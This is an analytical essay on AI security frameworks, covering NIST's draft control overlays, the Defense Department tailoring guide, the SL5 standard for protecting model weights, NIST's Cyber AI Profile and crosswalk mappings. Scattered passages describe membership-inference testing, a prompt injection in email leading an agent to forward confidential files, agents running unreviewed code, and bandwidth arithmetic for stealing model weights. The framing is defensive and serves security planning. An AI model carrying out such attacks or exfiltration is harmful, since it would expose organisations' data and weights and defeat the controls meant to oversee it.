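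**RA-05** requires an organization to scan its systems for weaknesses and leaves a blank for how often. NIST fills it with three occasions: when the system goes into service, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and "at organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment". The first two are useful additions. A company that scans on the first of each month and upgrades its machine learning software on the second would otherwise run the new version unscanned for four weeks. But the third still leaves the organization to choose the interval. NIST also does not define a significant change, so a company that retrains its model every night could reasonably treat every update as significant, or none of them. The catalog has a separate blank for how quickly to fix the weaknesses a scan finds, which the outline does not fill.

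The attack IDs are for model poisoning and targeted poisoning, which makes a model fail on particular inputs. Scanning helps only indirectly against these attacks. A scanner can detect a library version with a known flaw, or malicious code in a model file, either of which an attacker might use to reach the model. It will rarely detect a poisoned model, because altered weights look like ordinary ones.

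SC-07(10) covers preventing exfiltration, which in an ordinary system mostly means watching for data leaving the network. A deployed model can also disclose information through its answers, so NIST applies the control to deployment and maintenance. NIST leaves out training because it expects ordinary IT methods to be more effective there. That is reasonable for a company that fine-tunes a small model, but less so for a laboratory whose weights are already valuable before training ends.

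The first attack ID covers privacy attacks as a group. The other four cover model extraction; reconstruction, which recovers training records; membership inference, which works out whether a particular record was in the training data; and property inference, which reveals facts about the training data as a whole. Attackers could use membership inference on the résumé tool to find out who had applied to the company.

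The catalog requires tests for exfiltration at a frequency that the organization sets. NIST suggests basing the frequency on the sensitivity of the data and the importance of the system. It also suggests checking whether an attacker could introduce data that makes the model reveal more. A membership test of the résumé tool might use 400 résumés, half of them from the training data. Models often produce more confident scores for records they were trained on, so a tester would use the scores to guess which résumés were in the training data. Random guessing would get about 200 right, and a tester who got 260 right would have good evidence of a leak. The organization would need to decide how many correct guesses count as a failure, because the outline has no threshold.

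### What the entries add

According to a summary table in the outline, all 11 entries change the control's discussion, RA-05 also sets a parameter, and none changes a requirement.

The discussion in SP 800-53 is not binding, which matters to auditors. In the entry on quality metrics, for example, NIST writes that models "are not expected to be deployed" unless they meet the organization's own metrics. Because this statement is in the discussion, an organization that deployed a failing model would be ignoring NIST's advice, but an auditor might still find that the organization met the control.

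Added discussion can still have practical effects. Once NIST says that least privilege covers the accounts of training pipelines, an assessor is likely to ask for those accounts, and an organization will find it harder to argue that they are out of scope. Organizations can also keep using their existing procedures for the unchanged control text. The template has room for changes to requirements, and NIST describes the entries as illustrations. But the draft would be more useful if NIST filled in more of the blanks, at least with a minimum that organizations could make stricter.

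The finished overlay will be longer. NIST lists another 48 controls and enhancements that it may include, which would bring the total to 59, and also asks whether the catalog needs new controls. The candidates include input validation, output filtering, penetration testing and differential privacy, which adds random noise so that results reveal little about any one person. At the workshop, NIST asked whether there was a "magic number" of controls beyond which an overlay becomes overwhelming. A company that has already implemented the 287 items in the moderate baseline can manage 59 entries, especially since many only extend existing work. The baseline is a larger problem than the overlay for the ten-person chatbot company in the last section.

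### The assumption of a moderate baseline

NIST sought comments on the outline's assumption that the moderate baseline is a suitable starting point, and listed it first among the discussion topics for the overlay session. It asked participants whether the baseline adequately captures the risks of AI systems, whether it might miss new ones, and what alternatives NIST should consider.

The published summaries do not report an answer. NIST's blog post after the workshop describes ten themes from the discussions, including agents, governance and the difficulty of testing AI systems, but none about the baseline. The abstract of *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) mentions an update on the overlays but lists no theme about the baseline either. Participants asked for practical resources for smaller organizations and those already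 overwhelmed by AI adoption, which are the organizations least likely to have the moderate baseline in place.

Starting from a baseline makes sense because federal agencies must already select one, and without it NIST would have to repeat ordinary controls on passwords and backups in every volume. But organizations that start elsewhere may lack those controls. A small employer could buy the résumé tool, adopt the overlay, and carefully restrict the tool's accounts, yet lack the basic account management that makes those restrictions work.

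The overlay would also be incomplete for a system that needs more protection. An organization that rates its model high-impact has to implement the high baseline, which has 83 more items than the moderate one and may already include some of the overlay's additions. This overlap is a minor problem. The gap in all three baselines for insiders and highly skilled attackers is more serious, and an overlay based on the moderate baseline will not be enough for a company whose model is worth stealing. Even the maintenance scenario could exceed moderate impact if the machine is an aircraft engine rather than an office elevator.

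NIST could keep the assumption and make it easier to check. The template already has a field for assumptions, but the worked entries mostly fill it with general references to existing processes. If each entry named the baseline controls it depends on, a small company could confirm that it had those few controls before using the entry.

### Missed dates and a new name

NIST earlier planned to issue the first draft overlay early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The January outline moved the first drafts, of the method volume and the predictive AI volume, to the third fiscal quarter (April to June 2026). The others were to follow through 2026 and 2027, with final versions of the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed. On 2 December 2026, the project page still listed no draft of any volume.

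The top of the page showed its new name, Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), which NIST had adopted on 20 October. The five use cases are unchanged.

The taxonomy behind the overlays is also changing. On 9 November NIST released a draft with the same title, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), that uses the new terminology. The draft focuses on attacks on agents, indexes them separately, and is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). The outline's attack IDs refer to the 2025 edition, so NIST will have to check them against the new one before it issues an overlay.

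The delay is most inconvenient for companies that build chatbots and agents. Pillitteri and Vassilev presented generative AI as the first use case in September 2025, but NIST then wrote its outline for predictive AI. None of the 11 worked entries covers prompt injection. The closest, SI-03(08), is about detecting unauthorized commands. NIST recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as programmers check for malicious database queries. This check works when commands have a recognizable form, but a prompt injection can be an ordinary sentence.

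### The Defense Department's tailoring guide

The US Department of Defense (DoD, 2025) published the second version of its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* in July 2025, a month before NIST's concept paper for the overlays. The guide applies to every AI system that the department or its contractors operate, though not retroactively to systems already in use. However, the department expects organizations to apply it in their annual reviews of controls and, if feasible, when they upgrade older systems.

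The controls come from SP 800-53 and are selected using CNSSI 1253, an instruction for national security systems. Since 2023 the department has required all its organizations to use that instruction, even for systems that are not national security systems. CNSSI 1253 keeps the ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability separate instead of applying the highest rating to all three. A model that must stay secret but could be offline for a week would therefore need strong confidentiality controls, but not necessarily the strongest availability controls.

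The department relies heavily on ATLAS for its list of threats, which it supplemented with interviews and its own analysis. ATLAS is a catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems, published by the non-profit MITRE. An appendix maps the threats to phases of a system's life, from design to monitoring, and recommends controls for each. ATLAS covers ordinary steps of an intrusion, such as gaining access to a network and copying files out of it, as well as attacks on the model itself. It is therefore a better starting point than NIST's taxonomy for protecting model weights from conventional theft.

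The guide is less prescriptive than an overlay in that the department lets each organization decide which recommended controls are appropriate and feasible, but the surrounding process is stricter. System owners must document deviations from the baseline in the security plan, and an authorizing official decides whether to accept the risk of operating the system. If a deviation leaves a risk unmitigated, the organization must track that risk in a formal plan until it is closed. A private company can decline to use NIST's overlays without meeting any of these requirements.

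DoD also recommends that owners examine an AI system's outputs at least at every reauthorization, to see whether the system now handles different types of information and needs a higher impact level. For example, a model trained on routine supply records might start to produce reliable forecasts of troop movements. Each record may be harmless, but the forecasts are sensitive, so controls chosen for the original data could be too weak. NIST's outline has no such step because it fixes the impact level at moderate.

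A model may inherit controls from the computing infrastructure it runs on, and the department also wants the model's developers to see that infrastructure's known weaknesses. Otherwise, a team might rely on storage encryption because it had passed its assessment, unaware that the operator had found a flaw the previous week.

### An overlay for weights that states might steal

The draft *SL5 Standard*, cited in the first section for its controls on weights, is also an SP 800-53 overlay. The SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025. Its 100-person technical group includes security engineers from AI laboratories, government specialists and data center operators, according to *About The Security Level 5 Task Force*. The term "Security Level 5" comes from a 2024 RAND Corporation report on protecting model weights.

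Thiergart and colleagues chose the overlay format because high-security organizations already use SP 800-53, and because an overlay shows only what is new. They compare it to a "diff", a list of the changes between two versions of a file. The March 2026 version has 43 controls from 10 families. It mainly covers facilities, hardware and staff, since a laboratory that wants this level of security by 2028 or 2029 has to start building and buying years earlier. The group plans to map existing high-security baselines to its requirements in later versions.

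The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture* sets some requirements that are much more specific than NIST's discussion of least privilege and that an inspector can check. It calls for two encryption devices from different suppliers on each network link between facilities, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. It also requires buildings to meet a subset of the US intelligence community's construction standard for rooms that hold secrets, including protection against signals that leak from equipment.

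The physical limit on data leaving the weight enclosure is easier to judge with some arithmetic. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each takes one byte. Its weights then amount to 8 trillion bits, and the shortest time in which a thief could send all of them out is

time = size of the weights ÷ maximum rate of transfer.

At 10 gigabits per second, a common speed in data centers, copying the weights takes about 13 minutes. At 1 megabit per second, it takes 93 days. But a popular service may need more bandwidth than that to send its answers. Sending 200 characters a second to each of 10,000 users takes about 16 megabits per second, and a thief who used that entire connection could copy the weights in under six days. The limit would still give the laboratory time to notice, but how much time depends on how many users the enclosure serves and whether someone is watching the traffic.

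The related *SL5 Control Catalog* starts from Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's standard for cloud providers that handle information classified as secret. That standard combines four sets of requirements: FedRAMP's high baseline; CNSSI 1253; an overlay for classified information; and the department's additions to FedRAMP. Where two conflict, the later one in that order takes precedence. NIST also expects organizations to combine its AI overlays, but its outline has no rule for conflicts. If the generative AI volume requires a scan every 30 days and the agent volume requires one every seven, a company that runs both kinds of system on the same servers will have to decide which interval applies.

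## NIST's Cybersecurity Framework profile for AI

NIST's profile for AI is meant to help an organization decide which outcomes in the voluntary Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) to work on first, before it chooses safeguards. An overlay applies at a later stage and gives the organization a list of controls to operate.

Under the outcome PR.AA-05, an organization defines access permissions in a policy, enforces and reviews them, and follows the principle of least privilege. A company that reviews access to its model weights every 30 days achieves this outcome, but so, arguably, does one that reviews it every two years. An overlay could rule out the longer interval by setting the review frequency in AC-6(7), but a profile can only rate the outcome as urgent and add advice.

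### Six Functions and 106 outcomes

The current framework, CSF 2.0, has six Functions. Each contains Categories, and each Category contains Subcategories, which are the individual outcomes. In "PR.AA-05", PR is the Function Protect, AA is the Category on identity and access, and 05 is the Subcategory.

| Function | What the organization does | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Govern (GV) | Sets, communicates and monitors its strategy and policy for security risks | 31 |
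| Identify (ID) | Understands its current risks | 21 |
| Protect (PR) | Uses safeguards to manage them | 22 |
| Detect (DE) | Finds and analyzes possible attacks | 11 |
| Respond (RS) | Acts on the incidents it detects | 13 |
| Recover (RC) | Restores the systems and operations affected | 8 |

Nearly half of the outcomes are in Govern and Identify, so much of the framework is about making decisions and knowing what one has.

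NIST adapts the framework to shared interests in what it calls community profiles, and has made others for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) goes through all 106 Subcategories and notes what AI changes. It assumes that the organization already has a security program. The document, NIST IR 8596, is a preliminary draft released on 16 December 2025. According to NIST, more than 6,500 people had joined the group advising on it.

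The draft has three Focus Areas:

- Secure is about protecting an organization's AI systems, along with their data, their suppliers and the infrastructure they run on.
- Defend is about using AI for defense, for example to pick out real attacks from thousands of alerts, and about the risks of relying on it.
- Thwart is about resisting attackers who use AI, for instance to write convincing phishing emails or to run several stages of an intrusion with agents.

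A company that uses no AI could skip Secure and Defend, but it would still need Thwart. Barbara Cuthill, who co-wrote the draft, expects every organization will eventually have to deal with all three.

Each Subcategory is a row in a table, with a column of general advice and a column for each Focus Area. The general column also lists related SP 800-53 controls. Each Focus Area column contains a priority, advice and further references. The Defend column sometimes adds "opportunities", or ways AI could help achieve the outcome.

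### Priorities and "standard cybersecurity practices apply"

A priority of 1 ("High") marks outcomes that are most critical to a Focus Area and that an organization should usually address immediately. Outcomes rated 2 ("Moderate") come next. Outcomes rated 3 ("Foundational") are generally important but may be less urgent. Megas and colleagues stress that "Foundational" does not mean low priority and that the numbers do not reflect difficulty. They call the rating "a subjective exercise" based on observation and expert judgment, and expect organizations to change the numbers to suit their circumstances.

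The ratings can still be informative. PR.PS-02, which covers maintaining and replacing software, is rated 3 under Secure and Defend but 1 under Thwart, because attackers with AI may target neglected code. AI may leave a company less time to patch its software, though it doesn't much change how the company does it.

Many cells contain little or no advice beyond the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply". NIST uses it where it identified nothing unique to AI and considers an organization's existing security activities sufficient. These are separate claims, because existing activities could be insufficient in a way that NIST missed. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a later consultation, gives the example of encrypting model weights, which it treats as no different from encrypting other stored data. This is true of weights in storage, but a running model normally needs its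 weights decrypted in memory. The profile's row on data in use, PR.DS-10, has advice about what a model's answers might disclose but none about protecting the weights.

The phrase can also appear beside a high priority. Managing supplier risks (GV.SC-07) has a priority of 1 under Secure, even though the methods are largely the same as for other software. NIST says it includes a reason whenever it combines the phrase with a 1 or a 2, but it doesn't always do so. For example, monitoring networks (DE.CM-01) has a 1 under Thwart, but the cell contains only the phrase and a pointer to the Defend column.

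### Three rows in full

The table below condenses one row each from Govern, Protect and Detect. The number at the start of a cell is its priority.

| | GV.OC-04 | PR.PS-05 | DE.CM-09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Understand and communicate the critical services that outsiders depend on | Prevent people from installing or running unauthorized software | Monitor hardware, software, running programs and their data for possible attacks |
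| General advice | Tell users what AI can and cannot do for security; have guardrails and backup plans | Do not download or run code automatically; scan software and vet its source | Monitor all internal AI systems for unusual activity |
| Secure | 1: Explain the AI's intended use and limits, and what to do when it makes mistakes | 2: Restrict, isolate, supervise or forbid the running of code by agents | 1: Track the actions AI takes; inputs and outputs may need monitoring too |
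| Defend | 1: Explain how AI-enabled defense supports these services | 2: Block unapproved models and agent scripts | 1: Use AI to spot anomalies; watch AI tools for signs of manipulation, such as unexpected file writes |
| Thwart | 3: Standard practices apply | 1: Keep strict rules for installing software on production systems | 2: Watch for attacks that use the organization's own computing power |
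| SP 800-53 controls listed | 5 | 4 | 12 |

To achieve GV.OC-04, a company whose model-based transcription service is used by hospitals that depend on it has to know which hospitals these are and how long they could manage without it. The general advice about backup plans is relevant, but the advice under Secure is mostly about whether users understand the model's mistakes. That advice is worth following, but it is nearly the same as the advice under GV.OC-05 and GV.RR-04. A company could therefore claim progress on all three rows by writing one good user guide, without identifying the hospitals that depend on its service.

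Companies usually achieve PR.PS-05 by listing approved programs and blocking the rest, as in CM-7(5), one of the four controls in the row. This works less well for agents that write code. If Python is approved, an agent can use it to run a script that it has just written and no person has seen. The suggestion to isolate agents is therefore the most valuable part of the row. It is hard to reconcile with the general advice against allowing automatic execution of code "from any system", which, read literally, would rule out most coding agents.

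The DE.CM-09 row calls for new monitoring because AI can create data and run its own code, but it applies only standard practices to AI activity that a human initiates. This exception is too broad, because an employee might ask an agent to summarize their email, and a prompt injection in one of those emails could still make the agent forward confidential files. A company should monitor what an agent does no matter who started the task.

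### From one row to a work plan

At a hypothetical software company, 40 developers use coding agents, and the billing department has an AI assistant that analyzes invoices by running short scripts. To work on PR.PS-05, the security chief first compares the company's practices with that outcome. Staff cannot install unapproved programs on their laptops, but the agents can run any code they write, and some agents have passwords for the production database.

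The row is rated 2 under Secure, so a company following the draft's ratings would finish the outcomes rated 1 first. Here the chief moves the row up because an agent with production passwords could do serious damage.

The next step is to choose among the safeguards that the row leaves open. Developers need agents that can run code, so the company isolates them. The billing assistant can do its work with a fixed set of queries, so the company takes away its ability to run scripts. The resulting plan might look like this:

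| Task | Owner | Deadline | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every AI system that can run code | Head of IT | 2 weeks | Inventory, compared with invoices from AI suppliers |
| Replace the billing assistant's scripts with fixed queries | Billing product lead | 4 weeks | Failed attempt to make it run a harmless script |
| Run coding agents on isolated machines without production passwords | Head of engineering | 6 weeks | Machine settings; failed attempt to reach the database |
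| Require a developer's approval before an agent installs new software | Head of engineering | 8 weeks | Approval log, compared with the software installed |

Once these tasks are done, the company can turn them into permanent controls with a scope and a frequency, perhaps modeled on the SP 800-53 controls in the row. The profile supplied the outcome, a warning about agents and a short list of safeguards, and the company added everything an auditor could check.

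### Leaving AI undefined

Megas and colleagues leave the meaning of AI open to "the broadest sense of the term" rather than define it, because the field is changing quickly and they want the profile to remain useful. Their examples of AI systems include language models, search engines and load-balancing software, and their examples of techniques include A* search, a 1968 method for finding short routes.

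This has some merit. A definition written around today's language models might soon be out of date, and a supplier might use a narrow one to argue that its product is exempt. A voluntary document also doesn't need to define its scope as precisely as a law does.

Much of the advice fits only some of these systems. The general advice for GV.OC-05 begins with a warning that AI output is unpredictable. This is true of a chatbot, but ordinary route-finding software returns the same route whenever it gets the same map. The row on access permissions, PR.AA-05, calls for AI systems to have their own permissions and authorization policies, which makes sense for an agent but very little sense for a search function inside a warehouse program. Two companies running identical software could count different numbers of AI systems, such as four and 90, and both believe they were following the profile.

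A general definition would only partly solve this, because any definition broad enough to last would still cover very different systems. It would be better for each row to state which systems its advice is for. PR.PS-05 already does this under Secure, where the advice is about agents that can execute code, and readers will probably still understand that description in ten years. NIST's overlays reduce the same problem by treating each type of use separately.

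### Three purposes in one table

The profile puts the three Focus Areas side by side, so the people who manage access at a company can read one row and learn that agents need their own accounts, that AI might detect stolen passwords, and that attackers with AI may steal more of them. Three separate documents would repeat the same 106 outcomes, and busy teams might read only one.

But the ratings are much less useful when combined. In Protect, each Focus Area has seven to nine outcomes rated 1. These outcomes mostly differ between Focus Areas, so 13 of the 22 are rated 1 in at least one. Only protecting data in transit is rated 3 in all three. An organization that took all three Focus Areas seriously, as Cuthill expects, would have to give top priority to more than half of the Function's outcomes.

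The numbers are also hard to compare between columns. A 1 under Secure means the outcome is critical to protecting AI systems, but a 1 under Defend might mean either that AI tools for defense need this protection or that the task is a promising one for AI. GV.OC-03, on legal requirements, has a 1 under Defend and a 3 under the other two columns. Its Defend cell begins by suggesting AI for summarizing requirements and speeding up reviews, so a company without such a tool could easily read the 1 as advice to buy one. NIST acknowledges in its essay that readers may not know whether a Defend priority reflects the opportunities, the security advice or both.

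The single table is a sensible way for NIST to maintain the profile, but a view of one Focus Area at a time would serve most readers better.

### What reviewers asked for

NIST held a workshop on the draft in January 2026 and received more than 1,400 comments there and during the public comment period. NIST reports that participants did not want guidelines so specific that new technology would soon make them obsolete, but they also asked for use cases and illustrative examples. NIST could satisfy both requests by keeping the rows general and publishing the examples separately, where it can revise them more often.

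Participants also thought the draft was on track to provide a consistent AI taxonomy, meaning a shared set of terms. This was optimistic, since the draft does not define AI and its glossary is still to come. The workshop report by Megas and colleagues, published in August, lists the need for a consistent taxonomy among its key themes. Participants also wanted a filterable workbook and a machine-readable version.

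NIST followed up with three online working sessions in April and May, each open to up to 500 people, according to NIST (2026). The second session covered agents and zero trust, an approach in which a network verifies every request instead of trusting anything already inside it. NIST published essays for the other two sessions that marked its preferred changes. The table combines the April essay with NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the May session on usability.

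| Topic | Comments received | NIST's preferred change |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Unclear definitions and method | Remove them |
| "Standard cybersecurity practices apply" | Ambiguous, and may hide what AI changes | "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified" |
| Roles | Developers, deployers and users have different duties | Name the relevant roles in each row |
| Supply chain | Too generic, with too little about data | Add a separate section |
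| AI bill of materials, a list of what went into an AI product | Some want it included, others think it immature | Define a minimum list of contents |
| Format | A static PDF is hard to use | Add a workbook with a combined sheet and one for each Focus Area |

The workbook would fix most of the problems with reading three purposes at once. The bill of materials needs more work, because NIST's suggested minimum has 14 entries, including the model's architecture and training settings. A company that rents its model may not be able to fill those in.

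Removing the priorities is the largest change. NIST argues that they vary by sector, would soon be out of date, and could clash with those in other profiles an organization uses. A low rating might also make it harder for a security team to get funding for something its organization badly needs. These are good reasons not to impose one ranking on everyone. But without any ranking, the profile would be a commentary on 106 outcomes, and organizations already overwhelmed by AI would lose its guidance on where to start. NIST replies that organizations can use the advice and reasons in each row to help decide this, and that some of its other technology profiles also have no priorities.

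One option that NIST did not prefer seems better, which is to replace the priorities with a rating of how much AI changes ordinary practice (minimal, significant or substantial). NIST could judge this without knowing an organization's sector or budget, and readers could go straight to the rows where their existing program is most likely to fall short. NIST would need to assign the ratings carefully. In a mock-up of this option in NIST's slides, *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), the row on identities and credentials has a "Substantial" under Thwart, presumably as a placeholder, directly above the statement that standard practices apply.

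The new wording for that statement is better because it reports only what NIST looked for and did not find. But NIST's preferred definition of the new phrase still treats the existing program as sufficient for AI systems. NIST also considered a definition reminding organizations to apply their usual safeguards to AI components, their integrations and their outputs. That reminder would help companies whose existing controls don't yet cover their AI systems.

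None of these changes has yet appeared in a new draft. NIST planned to release an initial public draft in 2026, but in November the project page, titled NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* since the October renaming, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The roadmap in the April slides also includes a third workshop and possibly a second public draft before the final version. A company that uses the December 2025 priorities should write down its own reason for each one it relies on, since the next draft may not have any.

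## Mappings between frameworks and what they show

Each row of NIST's AI profile lists related SP 800-53 controls, so the profile is also a mapping. Most mappings are separate tables, and companies want them mainly to save work. A software supplier might have one customer that wants a SOC 2 report, another that wants an ISO 42001 certificate, and a third that sends the Cloud Security Alliance's questionnaire. All three will probably want to know who can read the model weights. If the three requirements match, the supplier can use the same access list for all of them.

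The Cloud Security Alliance maps its cloud catalog to other frameworks to reduce "compliance fatigue" (Chin, 2018, *Methodology for the Mapping of the Cloud Controls Matrix*). But many mappings don't record whether the matched items require the same thing.

### Five relations between two controls

*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes NIST's method for making mappings. It uses the term "concept crosswalk" for a table that only pairs up related items. Users of such a table still have to read both documents to learn how the items are related.

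A more informative style of mapping uses five relations from set theory. The table applies them to an invented control: "Every 30 days, review all accounts that can read the model weights."

| Relation of the weights control to the other control | Other control | How much of the other control the review satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | At 30-day intervals, check each account with read access to the weights | All |
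| Subset | Every 30 days, review all accounts in the company | Part |
| Superset | Every 30 days, review contractors' accounts that can read the weights | All |
| Intersects (overlap) | Every 30 days, review all contractors' accounts | Part |
| No relationship | Install smoke detectors in the data center | None |

A company can therefore reuse its evidence without further work only if its own control is equal to the one it is mapped to, or a superset of it.

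The mapper also has to record a rationale, which is whether the two items are similar in wording (syntactic), meaning (semantic) or the result of carrying them out (functional). Scarfone and colleagues compare two nearly identical NIST outcomes on managing credentials, one for authorized "users" and the other for authorized "individuals". The outcomes only overlap in wording but are equal in meaning, provided that both documents use the two words for the same people.

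Set relations work best between items of the same kind. NIST has a separate "supports" relation for linking a control to an outcome. The mapper can also specify whether the control is one possible way to achieve the outcome, a necessary part of it, or something to do beforehand.

Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording only the strongest direct relationships, because a table with every weak connection would be useless. So a missing link doesn't prove that two items are unrelated.

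### Why mappings do not chain

With dozens of frameworks in use, many pairs have no direct mapping, and it is tempting to go through a third framework. This can fail even when every link is correct. Consider three invented controls:

- A: Review who can read the weights, and train new staff in security.
- B: Review who can read the weights, and log every read.
- C: Log every read of the weights, and keep the logs for a year.

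A and B share the review, and B and C share the logging, but A and C have nothing in common:

A ∩ B = {review}, B ∩ C = {log}, A ∩ C = ∅

A company with perfect evidence for A would have none for C. Some relations do chain. If A is a superset of B, and B is a superset of C, then A includes everything in C, as long as both mappers used the same rationale and understood B the same way. Overlaps don't reliably chain, and a crosswalk doesn't show which relations are overlaps and which are supersets.

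Following a chain of mappings can connect controls that have little to do with each other. Open Security Architecture's crosswalk *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* links SP 800-53's SI-12, on managing and retaining information, to four controls in the matrix. These include DSP-02, which covers secure data disposal, and DSP-24, which covers the relevance of training data. Someone who followed the links from DSP-02 through SI-12 to DSP-24 would wrongly conclude that disk-wiping records help show that a company trained its model on suitable data.

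Chains can still help find candidate mappings. *Your ATs to Ts* (2025) connects attack techniques to tasks for securing the software supply chain, which had no direct mapping between them. One chain runs from "unsecured credentials" through SP 800-53 and NIST's secure software framework to a task on automated scanning tools. This makes sense because a scanner can find passwords left in code. But the researchers regard mapping as subjective, so they also used other methods, including a language model, and looked for agreement among the methods.

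Commercial tools can be less careful. The Art of Service's *Does API 1164 cover Cloud Security Alliance Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM) v4.0.1?* reports that holders of API 1164, a pipeline security standard, already have 11% of the Alliance's cloud catalog (21 of 197 controls). None of the 21 has a direct match. The tool counts each as covered because both frameworks map to the same third standard. The page identifies this as an inference, but only below the headline figure.

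### The gap table for the AI Controls Matrix

The Alliance compared version 1.1 of its matrix with five other frameworks, and Bregkou reports the results. "No gap" means the other framework fully covers a control in the matrix, and "full gap" means it does not cover it at all. The counts in each row add up to the matrix's 247 controls.

| Framework | What it is | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap | Alliance's rating |
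|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4 | German government criteria for AI cloud services | 210 (85%) | 34 (14%) | 3 (1%) | Highest |
| ISO 42001 | Standard for managing AI in an organization | 145 (59%) | 97 (39%) | 5 (2%) | High |
| AIUC-1 | Certification standard for AI agents | 70 (28%) | 73 (30%) | 104 (42%) | High |
| EU AI Act | European Union law | 50 (20%) | 112 (45%) | 85 (34%) | Moderate |
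| NIST AI RMF with AI 600-1 | Voluntary risk framework and its generative AI profile | 18 (7%) | 119 (48%) | 110 (45%) | Lower |

On these figures, a company that already meets ISO 42001 and wants to meet the matrix could start with 145 controls done and would have some work left on the other 102. The Cloud Security Alliance intends its mappings for this use. Its *AICM to AIUC-1 Mapping*, for example, is meant to help organizations with an AIUC-1 certificate meet the matrix.

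The table can't be used to work out how much of a framework the matrix covers. A framework with 2,000 requirements, 247 of them identical to the controls in the matrix, would get a perfect score of 247 with no gap, yet a company that implemented the whole matrix would have met only 12% of that framework. A framework with just ten requirements, each identical to a control in the matrix, would show 237 full gaps, although the same company would have met all of it. So the 50 in the EU AI Act's row does not mean that the matrix satisfies a fifth of the Act, nor does the 18 for NIST's risk framework mean that the matrix is a poor way to follow it.

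Bregkou cites the 59% for ISO 42001 as a reason to call the matrix an "implementation bridge" for companies seeking that certification, which seems to confuse the two directions. The matrix may well help those companies, but the 59% is not evidence of that. The relevant figure is the share of ISO 42001's requirements that the matrix meets.

Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 — SP 800-53 Coverage* estimates how much of each of 37 ISO 42001 clauses is covered by NIST's SP 800-53 catalog. The average is 53%. Eleven clauses have substantial coverage, 18 partial and eight weak, and none has full coverage. For example, NIST's controls provide for security policies in general but not for the AI policy that one clause requires. A federal contractor with a mature SP 800-53 program could therefore build on its existing controls for every clause, but would need to do more to meet each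 one.

The percentages also weight every control equally. A partial gap in the clock synchronization control counts as much as one in the control on agents' boundaries, though the second could matter far more to a company that runs agents.

### The rows count different things

The Alliance presumably counted C5, BSI's general catalog for cloud services, in its 85% figure for AIC4. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* describes AIC4 as having only AI-specific criteria and presupposing C5, and BSI advises customers to request audit reports on both. At most about 40 of the matrix's 247 controls are specific to AI, so AIC4 could hardly cover 210 of the 247 by itself.

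Something similar probably applies to ISO 42001. The public review draft of the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to ISO 42001 Mapping* compared the matrix with that standard "complemented by ISO 27001 and 27002", which cover general information security. Reavis (2025), in *Announcing the AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001 Mapping*, describes the references to those two as pointers that may help to close partial gaps, so it isn't clear how they affected the count. But the mapping found only five full gaps, even though the matrix has many data center and laptop controls, so the coverage can't all have come from ISO 42001, an AI management standard. A company that has ISO 42001 without ISO 27001 can't assume that it has 145 controls done.

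AIUC-1 also relies on companion standards, but the Alliance appears to have scored it without them, which accounts for most of its 104 full gaps. Bregkou explains that 97 of them are controls that AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to ISO 27001 and SOC 2, such as those on physical security, human resources and business continuity. Resilient Cyber also describes AIUC-1 as a complement to those two.

Bregkou gives this as one reason for the "High" rating. The other is that AIUC-1, like the matrix, is made up of security controls and is strong on subjects such as application security, data protection and threat management. Without the deliberate exclusions, its share of controls with no gap is

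70 ÷ (247 − 97) = 47%.

That is well above the 28% in the table but below ISO 42001's 59%. Most of the other 80 controls have partial gaps, and seven have full gaps.

It is fair to object that the Alliance makes this allowance for AIUC-1 but not for NIST's risk framework, which it rates "Lower" even though Bregkou calls its full gaps "by design" as well. Making the same allowance for NIST wouldn't change the order, though. If all 110 of NIST's full gaps were deliberate, the same calculation would give 18 ÷ 137, or 13%. The risk framework touches on many of the matrix's subjects but rarely in enough detail to cover a control.

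So "High" reasonably describes how well AIUC-1 matches the parts of the matrix it tries to match. It is a poor guide for a company that holds only AIUC-1, which would have to implement all 104 controls from scratch, even where AIUC-1 omits them deliberately. The seven gaps that are not deliberate include controls on prompt injection (AIS-15), secure model formats (MDS-13) and a list of a service's components (STA-09). The prompt injection gap is surprising in a standard written for agents.

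The table would be easier to use if the Alliance scored every framework twice, once alone and once with its companions. A company could then use the score that matches its certificates.

### Who checks a mapping

The people who make a mapping usually check it themselves, with some help from volunteers. The Cloud Security Alliance's task leaders drew up the mapping to AIC4, then opened it to public comment for about four weeks (Bregkou, 2025, *AICM Mapping to BSI AI C4 Catalogue Open 4 Public Peer Review*). An earlier Alliance mapping, between its cloud catalog and ISO 27001, went through two rounds of review and still came with a warning that it might contain technical inaccuracies.

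NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists tables that other organizations have submitted for its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST staff check that each table reflects the framework accurately, links it to a free resource and is not an advertisement. They do not endorse the other document or vouch that either document fully covers the other. Microsoft supplied the crosswalk to ISO 42001, which it made from the final draft of the standard, not the published version. The table places NIST's items beside ISO clauses without stating how they relate.

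Few people have measured how accurate mappings are. *AspisAI* (2026) compares seven of its own links between the Cybersecurity Framework and ISO controls with NIST's official references, and four match exactly. The other three point to different controls in the same ISO family. The paper does not count these as errors, but an auditor might, since neighboring controls can require different evidence. Seven links are also too few to show much. The paper also tests whether matching requirements by shared keywords can recover its curated links. This method did poorly, with an F1 score of about 0.30 out of 1, where both missed and false links lower the score.

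*AppSec Core* (2026) reports that one person made and reviewed all of its mappings for secure software development, and that nobody has measured whether a second expert would agree with them. Many other published mappings may be no better checked, but readers can't tell because this kind of disclosure is unusual.

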